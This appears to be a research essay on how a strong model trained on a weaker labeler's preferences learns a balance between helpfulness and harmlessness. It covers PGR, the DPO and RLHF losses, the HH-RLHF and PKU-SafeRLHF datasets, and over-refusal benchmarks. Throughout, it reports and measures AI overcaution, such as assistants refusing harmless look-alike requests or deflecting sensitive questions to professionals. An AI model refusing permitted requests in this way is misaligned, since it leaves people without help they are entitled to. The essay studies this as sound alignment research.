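# Which Helpfulness–Harmlessness Balance a Strong Student Learns from a Weaker Labeler

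## The question and the training setup

Developers train AI assistants partly on judgments in which a person or another model picks the better of two replies to a request. Research on weak-to-strong generalization studies what happens when the judge is less capable than the model being trained. This is a small-scale version of a problem that researchers expect to grow, in which people supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check. Most of this research examines whether the stronger model ends up more accurate than its judge. A narrower question is which balance the stronger model learns when the judgments weigh helpfulness (being useful to the person who asks) against harmlessness (not contributing to harm).

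Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, discusses the request "What common household chemicals can be combined to make a dangerous gas?" The model is to imagine 1,000 different people sending that message. A few may mean harm, but most are curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find anyway. The model should therefore tell people which products to keep apart and why. It should be more hesitant when someone asks for detailed instructions for making such gases at home.

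Now suppose that a small, cautious model does the judging. Whenever it compares a refusal with an informative reply to a question about dangerous gas, it picks the refusal. The larger model that learns from these choices has much better chemistry and could easily write the safe reply. The small model is the weak labeler and the larger one the strong student, and three things can happen:

- The student copies the labeler's balance, and refuses this question and others like it.
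- The balance shifts. The student may become more cautious than the labeler and refuse even a question about storing bleach, or more compliant, and hand out the instructions too.
- The student improves on the labeler: it explains what not to mix and still declines to give a recipe.

A student that has only become more compliant also answers the household question, so that question alone cannot distinguish a shift from an improvement. The test also has to include the request for a recipe.

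### The weak-to-strong protocol

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, describes the procedure that later studies have reused. It needs a dataset with gold labels, which are labels that the experimenters treat as correct.

1. Train a small pretrained model on gold labels for one part of the data. This is the weak labeler.
2. Run the labeler on fresh examples and keep its predictions as weak labels.
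3. Train a large pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak labels alone.
4. Train another copy of the large model on gold labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could have done with good supervision.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, apply the procedure to comparisons between replies. They split the training data in half, train a labeler of about one billion parameters on the gold half, and use it to relabel the other half for a student of eight billion. The labels are soft, meaning the student learns to match the labeler's probability that the first reply is better, say 0.7. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) uses a simpler division, with 4,000 examples each for gold training, weak labeling and testing.

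Burns and colleagues argue that a student can do better than the labels it learns from because a large pretrained model already represents much of what matters for the task, so the labeler only has to bring this knowledge out. But the training objective rewards agreement with the labeler even where the labeler is wrong, and with unlimited data, a student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would reproduce those errors. In the household example, a thousand labels favoring refusals are consistent with two different lessons. The student could learn to refuse what would help someone do harm, which would improve on the labeler's balance, or to refuse whatever mentions danger, which would copy it.

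The setup also differs from the future problem it stands in for. Today's students were pretrained on a great deal of human judgment, which may make good behavior artificially easy to bring out. A small model's mistakes may also be harder for them to imitate than human mistakes would be for a future system.

### Performance gap recovered, and what it leaves out

The usual summary of such an experiment is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

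$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{labeler}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{labeler}}$$

If the labeler scores 60%, the student 68% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 8 of the 20 points between the labeler and the ceiling, a PGR of 0.4. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its labeler, and 1 means it matched the ceiling. Values below 0 and above 1 also occur.

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family and typically recovered about half of the gap on language benchmarks when a labeler at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4. An extra loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Reward modeling, which means predicting which of two replies people prefer, is the task closest to the question of balance. On that task, students recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%.

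The low figure has not held in general. In experiments by Le and colleagues, Llama students trained in the plain way exceeded their own ceiling, with a PGR of 123% on one harmlessness dataset and 146% on another, while a Qwen student trained on a helpfulness dataset finished three points below its labeler. PGR also becomes erratic when there is little gap to recover. One Qwen student beat its labeler by only 0.82 of a percentage point but had a PGR of about 1,000%, which implies a gap of less than a tenth of a point. In such cases, the raw gain in points, which the same paper reports, is a safer measure.

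For a balance between two goals there is a deeper difficulty. Suppose that a test contains 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests, and that several models produce these (invented) results:

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests refused or handled safely | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labeler | 50 | 90 | 70% | 0 |
| Student A | 70 | 90 | 80% | 0.5 |
| Student B | 90 | 70 | 80% | 0.5 |
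| Student C | 75 | 75 | 75% | 0.25 |
| Ceiling | 90 | 90 | 90% | 1 |

Student A is plainly better than the labeler. Student B has the same PGR, but it answers far more harmless requests and lets through 20 more harmful ones. A model could get roughly Student C's modestly better figures just by refusing less readily, without being any better than the labeler at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. PGR also depends on the mix of requests in the test. If nine in ten were harmless, Student A's PGR would still be 0.5, while Student B's would rise to 0.94.

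Describing a model's balance therefore takes two numbers. The benign answer rate (R) is the share of harmless requests that the model answers, and the unsafe refusal rate (S) is the share of harmful requests that it refuses or handles safely. Few weak-to-strong experiments report both. Both 2026 studies treat helpfulness and harmlessness as separate tasks with separate data, so their labelers never have to trade one off against the other.

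### From a comparison to a trained model

The judgments usually come as preference pairs. Each contains a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. For the cautious labeler above, $y_w$ is the refusal and $y_l$ is the list of products to keep apart. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lay out the standard ways of learning from such pairs, and all of them start from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning scores into the outcomes of comparisons:

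$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $r$ is a hidden score for each response, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Adding five points to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a preference pair carries no information about whether either response was acceptable.

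A reward model is a network that learns the scores. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

which pushes the preferred response's score above the rejected one's. With soft labels, where the labeler gives probability $q$ to the first response and the student gives $p$, the loss for a pair becomes $-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$. It is smallest when the student is exactly as sure as the labeler.

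In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the assistant itself, written $\pi$, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The second term penalizes the assistant for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because a reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those it learned from, and an assistant that drifts too far can get high scores for bad replies.

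Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. For any scoring function, the best assistant under the RLHF objective has a known form: take the starting model's probability for each response and multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescale. Read backwards, this gives the score in terms of the assistant, $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. That quantity cancels when Bradley–Terry subtracts one score from the other, which leaves a loss on the assistant directly:

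$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and it gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

In a weak-to-strong experiment, the strong student can be a reward model or the assistant itself. Burns and colleagues stop at the reward model and measure how often it ranks pairs correctly. This accuracy gives little direct information about R and S, which describe how an assistant responds to users. With either kind of student, the training data record that the labeler preferred the refusal but not why, so the student has to infer the reason.

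### What the two goals mean in common datasets

Studies in this literature often use two public collections of preference pairs, which define helpfulness and harmlessness differently. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) still uses one of them and a 10,000-example version of the other.

The older is HH-RLHF, collected at Anthropic and described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness part, they asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful reply, which counts as the worse one in training. The researchers left the meaning of "helpfulness"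 and "harmlessness" largely to the workers' intuition. The dataset has about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

Because crowdworkers picked the worst reply, the harmlessness data show what to avoid but rarely what a thoughtful answer to a risky request looks like. This affects the balance because a flat "I can't answer that" is enough to score well. Earlier in the project, many of the trained assistants answered any remotely sensitive question with advice to seek professional help. The labels are also noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Gold labels in such an experiment are trusted by convention, and a ceiling model trained on them inherits whatever bias the crowdworkers had.

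*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives the same pair of responses separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, annotators consider accuracy, then how informative and concise a response is and how well it follows the instructions. They ignore harm, so they prefer the more concise of two sets of directions for stealing company secrets. For harmlessness, they judge the request and response together, and a safe response to a dangerous request counts as safe. Each response is also labeled safe or unsafe, which a comparison alone does not show. The dataset has 166,800 preference annotations. Some are single labels for which the annotator weighed both goals at once, and only these contain a trade-off.

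Helpfulness and harmlessness do not conflict on most requests. A model can explain a tax form without being any less safe, and Anthropic calls the cases of conflict rare. According to the annotation guidelines of Ji and colleagues, the conflict arises mainly in unsafe requests, where a more accurate and complete answer about building a bomb, for example, is worse for safety. The conflict is strong in HH-RLHF, which contains many such requests by design. Bai and colleagues found that a model trained mainly to score replies on one goal did much worse than chance on the other, though a model trained on a mixture could learn both. A model that had learned nothing relevant would be right about 50% of the time, so a result far below that means that the features that marked a good reply for one goal marked a bad reply for the other.

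Even for a harmful request, though, whether helpfulness and harmlessness conflict depends on the responses being compared. In one PKU-SafeRLHF example, a user wants to bribe an official without leaving evidence. The first response explains how. The second warns that bribery is illegal and suggests a lawyer who could help settle the case, and annotators judged it both safer and more helpful. In other pairs, one response is labeled safer and the other more helpful. *Safe RLHF* (2023), an earlier project that also had annotators rank responses separately for each goal, gives an example in which the more helpful response is the harmful one.

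A more capable model can sometimes write a response that avoids the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. An earlier model, o3, had learned either to comply or to refuse. It gave full details in response to a technically worded question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge, but refused a blunter request for the same facts. The newer training adds the option of giving general guidance without operational detail. The reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, so a clearly unsafe reply gets no reward however helpful it is. In a comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training, the model trained with the new method gave safer replies to requests with both legitimate and harmful uses and about equally safe replies to other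 requests. Its safe replies were also more helpful.

So a better balance exists, at least for some requests and for a model able to write the middle reply. But OpenAI did not restrict itself to a weaker labeler's choices. A labeler that always prefers refusals never chooses the middle reply, so a student trained on its labels would have to learn to give that reply despite them.

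## Measuring where a labeler stands between helpfulness and harmlessness

An experimenter has to measure the labeler's balance before checking whether a student copied it. The benign answer rate R is the share of harmless requests the labeler answers, and the unsafe refusal rate S is the share of harmful requests it refuses. A change in one rate is hard to interpret without the other, because a student that refuses more harmful requests than its labeler may have become better at recognizing them or may refuse more requests of every kind.

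### Discrimination and lean

Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, separate these possibilities with a two-state model from statistical physics. A request $x$ is either harmless (+1) or harmful (−1). The response is either an answer or a refusal, and clarifying questions and other cautious replies count as refusals. The probability of an answer is

$$P(\text{answer} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta(A - Qx)}}$$

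$A$ is the general tendency to refuse, and raising it makes an answer less likely for any request. $Q$ measures how strongly the response depends on the kind of request. At $Q = 0$, the model treats harmless and harmful requests alike. $\beta$ controls how random the responses are.

The next step uses the logit, the logarithm of the odds: $\text{logit}(p) = \ln[p/(1-p)]$. It is 0 for a probability of 50%, 1.39 for 80% and 2.20 for 90%. Setting $x = 1$ gives R, and setting $x = -1$ gives the probability of answering a harmful request, which is $1 - S$. So

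$$\text{logit}(R) = \beta(Q - A), \qquad \text{logit}(S) = \beta(Q + A)$$

Adding these removes $A$, and subtracting the first from the second removes $Q$:

$$K = \text{logit}(R) + \text{logit}(S) = 2\beta Q$$

$$\text{lean} = \text{logit}(S) - \text{logit}(R) = 2\beta A$$

K is discrimination, which Du and colleagues call hazard discrimination capability. All balances with the same K form one trade-off curve. Lean is the position on that curve, and positive values mean caution.

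Suppose a labeler has R = 0.80 and S = 0.90. Its odds of answering are 4 to 1 for a harmless request and 1 to 9 for a harmful one. The first odds are 36 times the second, and K is the logarithm of 36, or 3.58. Three invented students show the outcomes that a weak-to-strong experiment has to tell apart:

| Model | R | S | K | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labeler | 0.80 | 0.90 | 3.58 | 0.81 |
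| Student that copies | 0.80 | 0.90 | 3.58 | 0.81 |
| Student that shifts toward caution | 0.70 | 0.94 | 3.60 | 1.90 |
| Student that improves | 0.88 | 0.94 | 4.74 | 0.76 |

The last two students handle harmful requests equally well. The cautious one lost ten points of R in doing so and stayed on the labeler's curve. The improved one moved to a better curve with nearly the same lean.

The same calculation explains a case from the earlier table of PGR figures. The labeler had rates of 50% and 90%, and its student had rates of 75% and 75%, for a PGR of 0.25. The labeler and student both have a K of 2.20, so the apparent gain came entirely from refusing less readily.

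### Testing the curve with refusal tokens

Any two rates between 0 and 1 can be converted into a K and a lean, so testing the prediction that K stays the same when only the readiness to refuse changes takes more than one measurement. Du and colleagues tested this prediction on published results from a model whose readiness to refuse can be adjusted directly.

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) built that model in *Refusal Tokens*. During training, they put a special token at the start of each response, one for refusals and another for answers, so the trained model starts each response by assigning a probability to the refusal token. The developer picks a threshold T, and the model emits the refusal token only if that token's probability exceeds T. Raising T reduces refusals without retraining. The token makes a refusal likely but not certain, so the rates have to be measured on the full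 responses.

Du and colleagues read twelve points off a published graph for a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. K changed little, averaging 3.47 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while lean went from about 4.3 (strong caution) to −1.5 (moderate compliance).

A second version of the model had also trained on contrast data, which are answerable requests that resemble ones it should refuse. Its K was higher, at 4.47 on average, but also less steady, with a standard deviation of 0.45:

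| Training | Point on the graph | R | S | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without contrast data | First | 0.37 | 0.98 | 3.21 |
| | Highest K | 0.66 | 0.96 | 3.77 |
| | Last | 0.92 | 0.71 | 3.25 |
| With contrast data | First | 0.38 | 0.98 | 3.31 |
| | Highest K | 0.91 | 0.93 | 4.93 |
| | Last | 0.96 | 0.71 | 4.09 |

In the second version, changing only the threshold moved K by up to 1.6, more than the gap between the labeler and the improved student in the invented example. A likely reason is that the two-state model treats all harmless requests as identical, although some look far more dangerous than others. A higher K is therefore most convincing when the student's lean is close to the labeler's.

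The test queries also limit what this check can establish about harm. Jain and colleagues used 1,000 queries that a model should refuse and 379 that it should answer, but only one of the five refusal categories concerns safety; others include requests such as ill-posed questions. The results support the shape of the curve for refusals in general, but are weaker evidence about telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

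### The same idea in signal detection theory

Psychologists have long used a similar pair of numbers. Signal detection theory describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence passes some threshold. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is how well the observer separates signal from noise, and the criterion, $c$, is where the observer puts the threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply this to refusals by treating a harmful request as the signal. In terms of R and S, their formulas become

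$$d' = z(S) + z(R), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(R) - z(S)]$$

where $z$ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. $d'$ plays the part of K, and $c$ that of lean with the sign reversed, so a lower $c$ means more refusal. The invented labeler has a $d'$ of 2.12 and a $c$ of −0.22.

Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the user's message. Every model refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering. More explicit prompts also made the models refuse more readily, while average $d'$ barely changed, from 2.36 with vague instructions to 2.41 with the most explicit ones. The kind of prompt affected $d'$ less, and less consistently, than it affected readiness to refuse. Three of the models received only 28 to 30 requests each, so the results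 for the other ten are more reliable. Because instructions can change a labeler's lean this easily, an experimenter should measure the labeler under the instructions it will have when it labels.

In a related setting, a model's size was a poor guide to its lean. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 44 open models whether using a given tool was wise in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a family of models. The criterion did not show the same pattern, and two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model fell on opposite sides of neutral. If judgments of harm work similarly, a small labeler will usually have a lower K than its student, but it could lean either way.

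### Measuring a labeler that only judges

In most weak-to-strong experiments on preferences, the labeler only picks between responses. An experimenter can still measure its balance as a judge by giving it pairs of one refusal and one answer. R is the share of pairs for harmless requests in which the labeler picks the answer, and S is the share of pairs for harmful requests in which it picks the refusal.

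Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, a test for models that score responses, include 250 pairs of the harmless kind and 154 of the harmful kind. *RM-Bench* (2024) has a similar division. Lambert and colleagues report the two rates for each judge, from which K and lean follow:

| Judge | R | S | K | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | 0.936 | 0.974 | 6.31 | 0.94 |
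| StableLM 2 12B Chat | 0.568 | 0.916 | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| Zephyr 7B Gemma | 0.924 | 0.513 | 2.55 | −2.45 |

StableLM and Zephyr discriminate about equally well, averaging 74% and 72% accuracy across the two sets, but as labelers they would produce very different training data. StableLM would choose a refusal for over 40% of these harmless requests, and Zephyr would choose the harmful answer for nearly half of the harmful ones.

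Another judge in the same test, ArmoRM, picked the refusal in all 154 harmful pairs, so its S is 1 and the logit is infinite. The usual fix, which Gupta and Tanwisuth also use, is to add 0.5 to the number of refusals picked and 1 to the number of pairs. S then becomes 154.5/155, or about 0.997.

To measure a judge's own balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, its instructions must not indicate whether a request should be refused. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) uses one rubric for pairs where refusal is required and another for pairs where the model should respond. That is reasonable for testing whether a judge can apply a rule, but it hides the judge's own balance because the rubric already specifies whether to prefer a refusal.

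A model can balance helpfulness and harmlessness differently when it judges responses than when it writes them. As a judge, it compares the two responses it is given, so it may prefer a polite refusal to a clumsy harmful answer only because the refusal is better written. As an assistant, it writes its own response, and training may have given it a habit of refusing that has little effect on its comparisons.

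*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), a test of over-refusal, provides some indirect evidence of such a difference. To check that their test requests were harmless, Cui and colleagues took a majority vote of three models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro. They rejected Claude 3 Opus as a voter because they considered it too conservative. Yet as assistants, both models refused most of the hardest requests that had passed the vote (88% for Gemini and 91% for Claude). This evidence is only suggestive, since Gemini may have been outvoted on some of those requests, and judging a request differs from comparing two replies.

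In a weak-to-strong experiment, the labeler's balance as a judge matters more, because the student learns from its judgments. Measuring how the labeler responds to users could give the wrong starting point.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

Harmless requests that look dangerous reveal more about over-refusal than ordinary ones, which nearly every model answers. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 such requests, written by hand, with 25 for each of ten types. The types include words with a second meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), violence in video games, definitions and historical events. Another 200 requests are harmful counterparts, most made with small edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". A model that reacts only to the word "kill" will either refuse the harmless request or answer the harmful one.

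With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless requests and partly refused another 22%. GPT-4 fully refused 6% and partly refused 2%. Röttger and colleagues suggest that these refusals come from oversensitivity to particular words, perhaps because those words appeared mostly in harmful requests during safety training.

XSTest has become too easy for leading models. The current models tested in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) refuse between 0.4% and 2.8% of the harmless requests. The test may still suit a small labeler, but with a strong student, R would be so close to 1 that a few responses could change K considerably.

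OR-Bench is larger and harder. Cui and colleagues had a model write harmful requests and then rewrite each one as several harmless requests that might still trigger a refusal. After filtering these by majority vote, they had 80,000 requests. They also made a hard set of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused, and added 600 harmful requests to identify models that answer everything.

Across 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Much of the difference between models at the time therefore appeared to be a difference in lean. There were exceptions. GPT-4 Turbo and the last GPT-3.5 Turbo both refused 12.7% of the hard harmless requests, but the GPT-4 models were much better at refusing harmful ones, which is a gain in K.

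K and lean both depend on the test. Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of the harmless XSTest requests but refused 38% of OR-Bench's hard set. Dong and colleagues similarly note that the criterion depends on each benchmark's mix of examples when the labels are just yes or no. Comparing a labeler with its student therefore requires testing both on the same requests, and a model with a lean of zero on one test is not necessarily neutral in general.

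### When the best reply is neither an answer nor a refusal

All these numbers depend on what counts as a refusal. Simple programs look for opening phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they wrongly count a response as a refusal when GPT-4 offers condolences for a dead hamster and then explains how to dispose of it. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* found that phrase matching overstated GPT-5 mini's refusal rate, at 33% against 21% when a judge read the responses, and understated Claude Opus 5's, at 7% against 11.5%. Some refusals do not come from the model. On OR-Bench's hard set, a separate classifier blocked 17% of the requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6%.

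Partial answers are a harder problem. Röttger and colleagues coded them separately, so we can compare the results of counting them as refusals and as answers. For a Mistral model with a safety prompt, counting them as refusals gives R = 0.81 and S = 0.97, a lean of 1.9. Counting them as answers gives R = 0.90 and S = 0.88, a lean of −0.3. The model looks clearly cautious under the first method and slightly compliant under the second, while K changes less, from 4.8 to 4.2.

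In the household chemicals example, safety advice given in place of a recipe counts toward S, because S includes safe handling. Gupta and Tanwisuth's binary analysis counts such safe help as a failure to refuse, so a model that learned to give it would appear to have become less safe. Safe help is also difficult to identify. A person who checked 105 of their automated labels agreed with 69% of them, and most of the disagreements involved safe help.

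Even with careful coding, S gives a flat refusal and a useful safe reply the same score. Cui and colleagues call refusal "a false binary" for this reason. A labeler tested only on refusals and full answers might have an excellent K and still prefer a refusal to a useful safe reply. Testing for this preference requires two more kinds of pairs for harmful requests, one comparing the useful safe reply with a refusal and the other comparing it with full compliance. A good judge would pick the useful safe reply both times, while the cautious labeler in the household example would pick it only over full compliance.

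## How labeling rules and data proportions set the balance in the labels

An experimenter who turns a labeler's judgments into training data chooses how to rank a refusal against an answer, what share of the pairs concerns harm, and which pairs to discard. Each choice can make the labels more cautious or more compliant, even if the labeler's judgments stay the same.

### The safety-first rule and the weighted sum

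The table compares three replies to the earlier request for detailed instructions for making a dangerous gas from household chemicals. One refuses flatly, another explains what not to mix and why, and the third gives the recipe. Each reply has invented scores from 0 to 10 for how helpful and how harmful it is.

Under the safety-first rule, the more helpful of two responses wins if both are safe. Otherwise, the safer one wins. Under a weighted-sum rule, each response's total is its helpfulness score minus a weight times its harm score, and the response with the higher total wins.

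| Reply | Helpfulness | Harm | Safe? | Total, weight 0.5 | Total, weight 2 | Total, weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety advice | 5 | 1 | Yes | 4.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Recipe | 9 | 8 | No | 5 | −7 | −31 |

The safety-first rule ranks the advice first, the refusal second and the recipe third. With the weighted sum, the choice of weight sets the balance. Any weight between 1 and 4 gives the same order as the safety-first rule, but a weight below 1 ranks the recipe above the refusal, and a weight above 4 ranks the refusal above the advice.

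The safety-first rule uses no weight, but its result depends on where the labeler draws the line between safe and unsafe. A cautious labeler might call the advice unsafe because it names the chemicals, and the refusal would then rank above it however useful the advice is. Small differences in harm below that line don't count. If the labeler gives a harmless answer about storing bleach a harm score of 1, the answer still ranks above a refusal under the safety-first rule, whereas a large enough weight on harm would reverse the result.

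Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used the safety-first rule as a simple baseline in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*. They applied it to PKU-SafeRLHF, which has the separate labels the rule needs, and trained assistants with DPO. Despite the rule's name, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way was less cautious than the same model trained with Safe RLHF. It refused 6.7% of a set of harmless factual questions, against 21.2% for the Safe RLHF model. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, scored its harmlessness at 6.5, against 8.4.

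The difference may come from the training method rather than the labeling rule, because Safe RLHF uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO. In the same paper, Liang and colleagues switched their own method, which merges separately trained models, from DPO to reinforcement learning, and refusals of harmless questions rose from 10% to 70%.

### Credit for safe partial help

OpenAI has published two methods that write the ranking into the reward itself, and they treat the safety advice very differently.

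Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, start from a written policy that assigns each kind of request an ideal type of response. For criminal advice, this is a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. For someone who expresses a wish to self-harm, it is a more empathetic reply that still declines to give methods. For harmless requests, including ones that mention dangerous subjects, it is a full answer. The method then works as follows:

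1. Break the policy into simple statements about a response, such as "contains an apology", "is judgmental" or "complies with some part of the request".
2. Have a language model, the grader, estimate the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true of a given response.
3. Write rules that rank combinations of these statements. For a request that the model should refuse, a clean refusal ranks above a judgmental one, which ranks above disallowed content.
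4. Fit a weight $w_i$ for each statement so that the total reward reproduces the ranking.

The total reward for a response $c$ to a prompt $p$ adds the weighted statements to the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

The fitting step penalizes any pair in which the better response does not outscore the worse one by at least one point. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are only about 20 weights for each type of response.

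In human evaluations, a model trained with these rewards answered 97.0% of harmless requests, and 97.3% of all its responses were free of disallowed content. A model trained on human safety labels produced no disallowed content but answered only 84.7% of harmless requests. The safety figures include responses to harmless requests, so they differ from S and cannot be used to calculate K.

Mu and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the weak-to-strong question, in which they changed the size of the grader and kept the rules and the student fixed. The smallest of four graders judged the statements correctly 44% of the time, and the largest 94%. Safety stayed about the same across graders, but students trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests. Two of the graders were smaller than the student, so in those runs a weaker model applying the same written policy produced a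 more cautious student. The helpfulness score came from a large reward model, so this was only partly a case of weak supervision.

In the paper's simplified example, a response that answers any part of a request the model should refuse goes in the lowest tier, so these rules do not always favor partial help. If the policy lists the gas recipe among such requests, the safety advice could rank below the flat refusal.

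Safe-completion training, the GPT-5 method described earlier, changes this. Besides direct answers and general guidance, Yuan and colleagues show the model examples of refusals that offer a constructive alternative. Reinforcement learning then uses the product of the helpfulness and safety scores as the reward,

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $s$ runs from 0 for a severe violation of the safety policy to 1 for full compliance, and $h$ is helpfulness, also from 0 to 1. A response can earn a high $h$ directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by serving the user's underlying goals with relevant alternatives or a well-explained refusal.

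Suppose the flat refusal gets $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, the safety advice $h = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, and the recipe $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0$. Their rewards are 0.1, 0.5 and 0. If the grader has some doubts about the advice and lowers its $s$ to 0.8, the advice's reward falls to 0.4, still well above the refusal's. Under the safety-first rule, the same doubts could lead the grader to label the advice unsafe, and it would lose to the refusal.

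In the controlled comparison described earlier, between two models that differed only in safety training, human reviewers also compared responses to 2,000 prompts on illicit behavior without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%; the rest were ties. In automated grading, however, the safe-completion model gave unsafe responses to malicious requests about illicit behavior slightly more often, though Yuan and colleagues think these additional failures were probably less severe.

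Much of the gain in helpfulness came on malicious requests, where the average rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. A flat refusal gets the lowest score by definition, so this rise shows that the model learned to offer something better. We can infer little about R from this gain, because R counts only harmless requests.

### The share of pairs about harm

In 2022, Bai and colleagues ran the main experiment on proportions. They trained reward models on eleven mixtures of HH-RLHF data, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Each mixture had about 42,000 comparisons, so only the proportions changed. At the two extremes, accuracy on the neglected goal fell below chance, as described earlier. Between the extremes, larger models were less sensitive to the exact mix.

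Changing the weight on the harmlessness loss gave a similar result. When the weight rose from 1 to 10, helpfulness accuracy dropped by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. The suggested explanation is that a reward model first classifies the request and then scores the response accordingly. Larger models may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones, so extra examples of one kind interfere less with what they learn about the other.

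If this holds in weak-to-strong training, the proportions should matter less for a strong student than for its labeler. But the labeler is usually a small model trained on some mixture of gold labels, and a mix that leans heavily toward harm could make it too cautious. Even a student that is good at separating the two kinds of request would then be learning from labels that favor refusal for both. The 2022 experiment did not test this, because all of its labels came from people. It also measured how well models rank pairs, not R and S.

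Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) later reproduced part of the result in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 small reward models on the same dataset, using only the helpfulness part, only the harmlessness part, or both. On XSTest pairs, the harmlessness-only models scored the refusal higher for 98.7% of harmful requests but scored the answer higher for only 5.8% of harmless ones. That gives a K of about 1.5 and a lean of about 7.1, which is extreme caution. On the harder of two sets of ordinary helpfulness comparisons, these models were right 16% of the time, again far below chance.

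Training on both parts restored most of the ordinary helpfulness. On the same harder set, the mixed models were right 94% of the time, about as often as the helpfulness-only models. Across all the tests, though, the mixed models often did worse than the specialists. Of the judgments that at least one specialist got right, the mixed models also got right, on average, only 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. The study used only one mixture between the extremes, so it does not retest whether larger models are less sensitive to proportions.

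Assistants, like reward models, are sensitive to the proportions of their training data. In *AutoMixAlign* (2025), a model trained only on safety data reached a perfect score on Toxigen, a test of toxic language, but became less helpful. When training combined safety and helpfulness data, the standard weighting significantly lowered scores on one helpfulness test, and uniform weighting avoided most of the loss.

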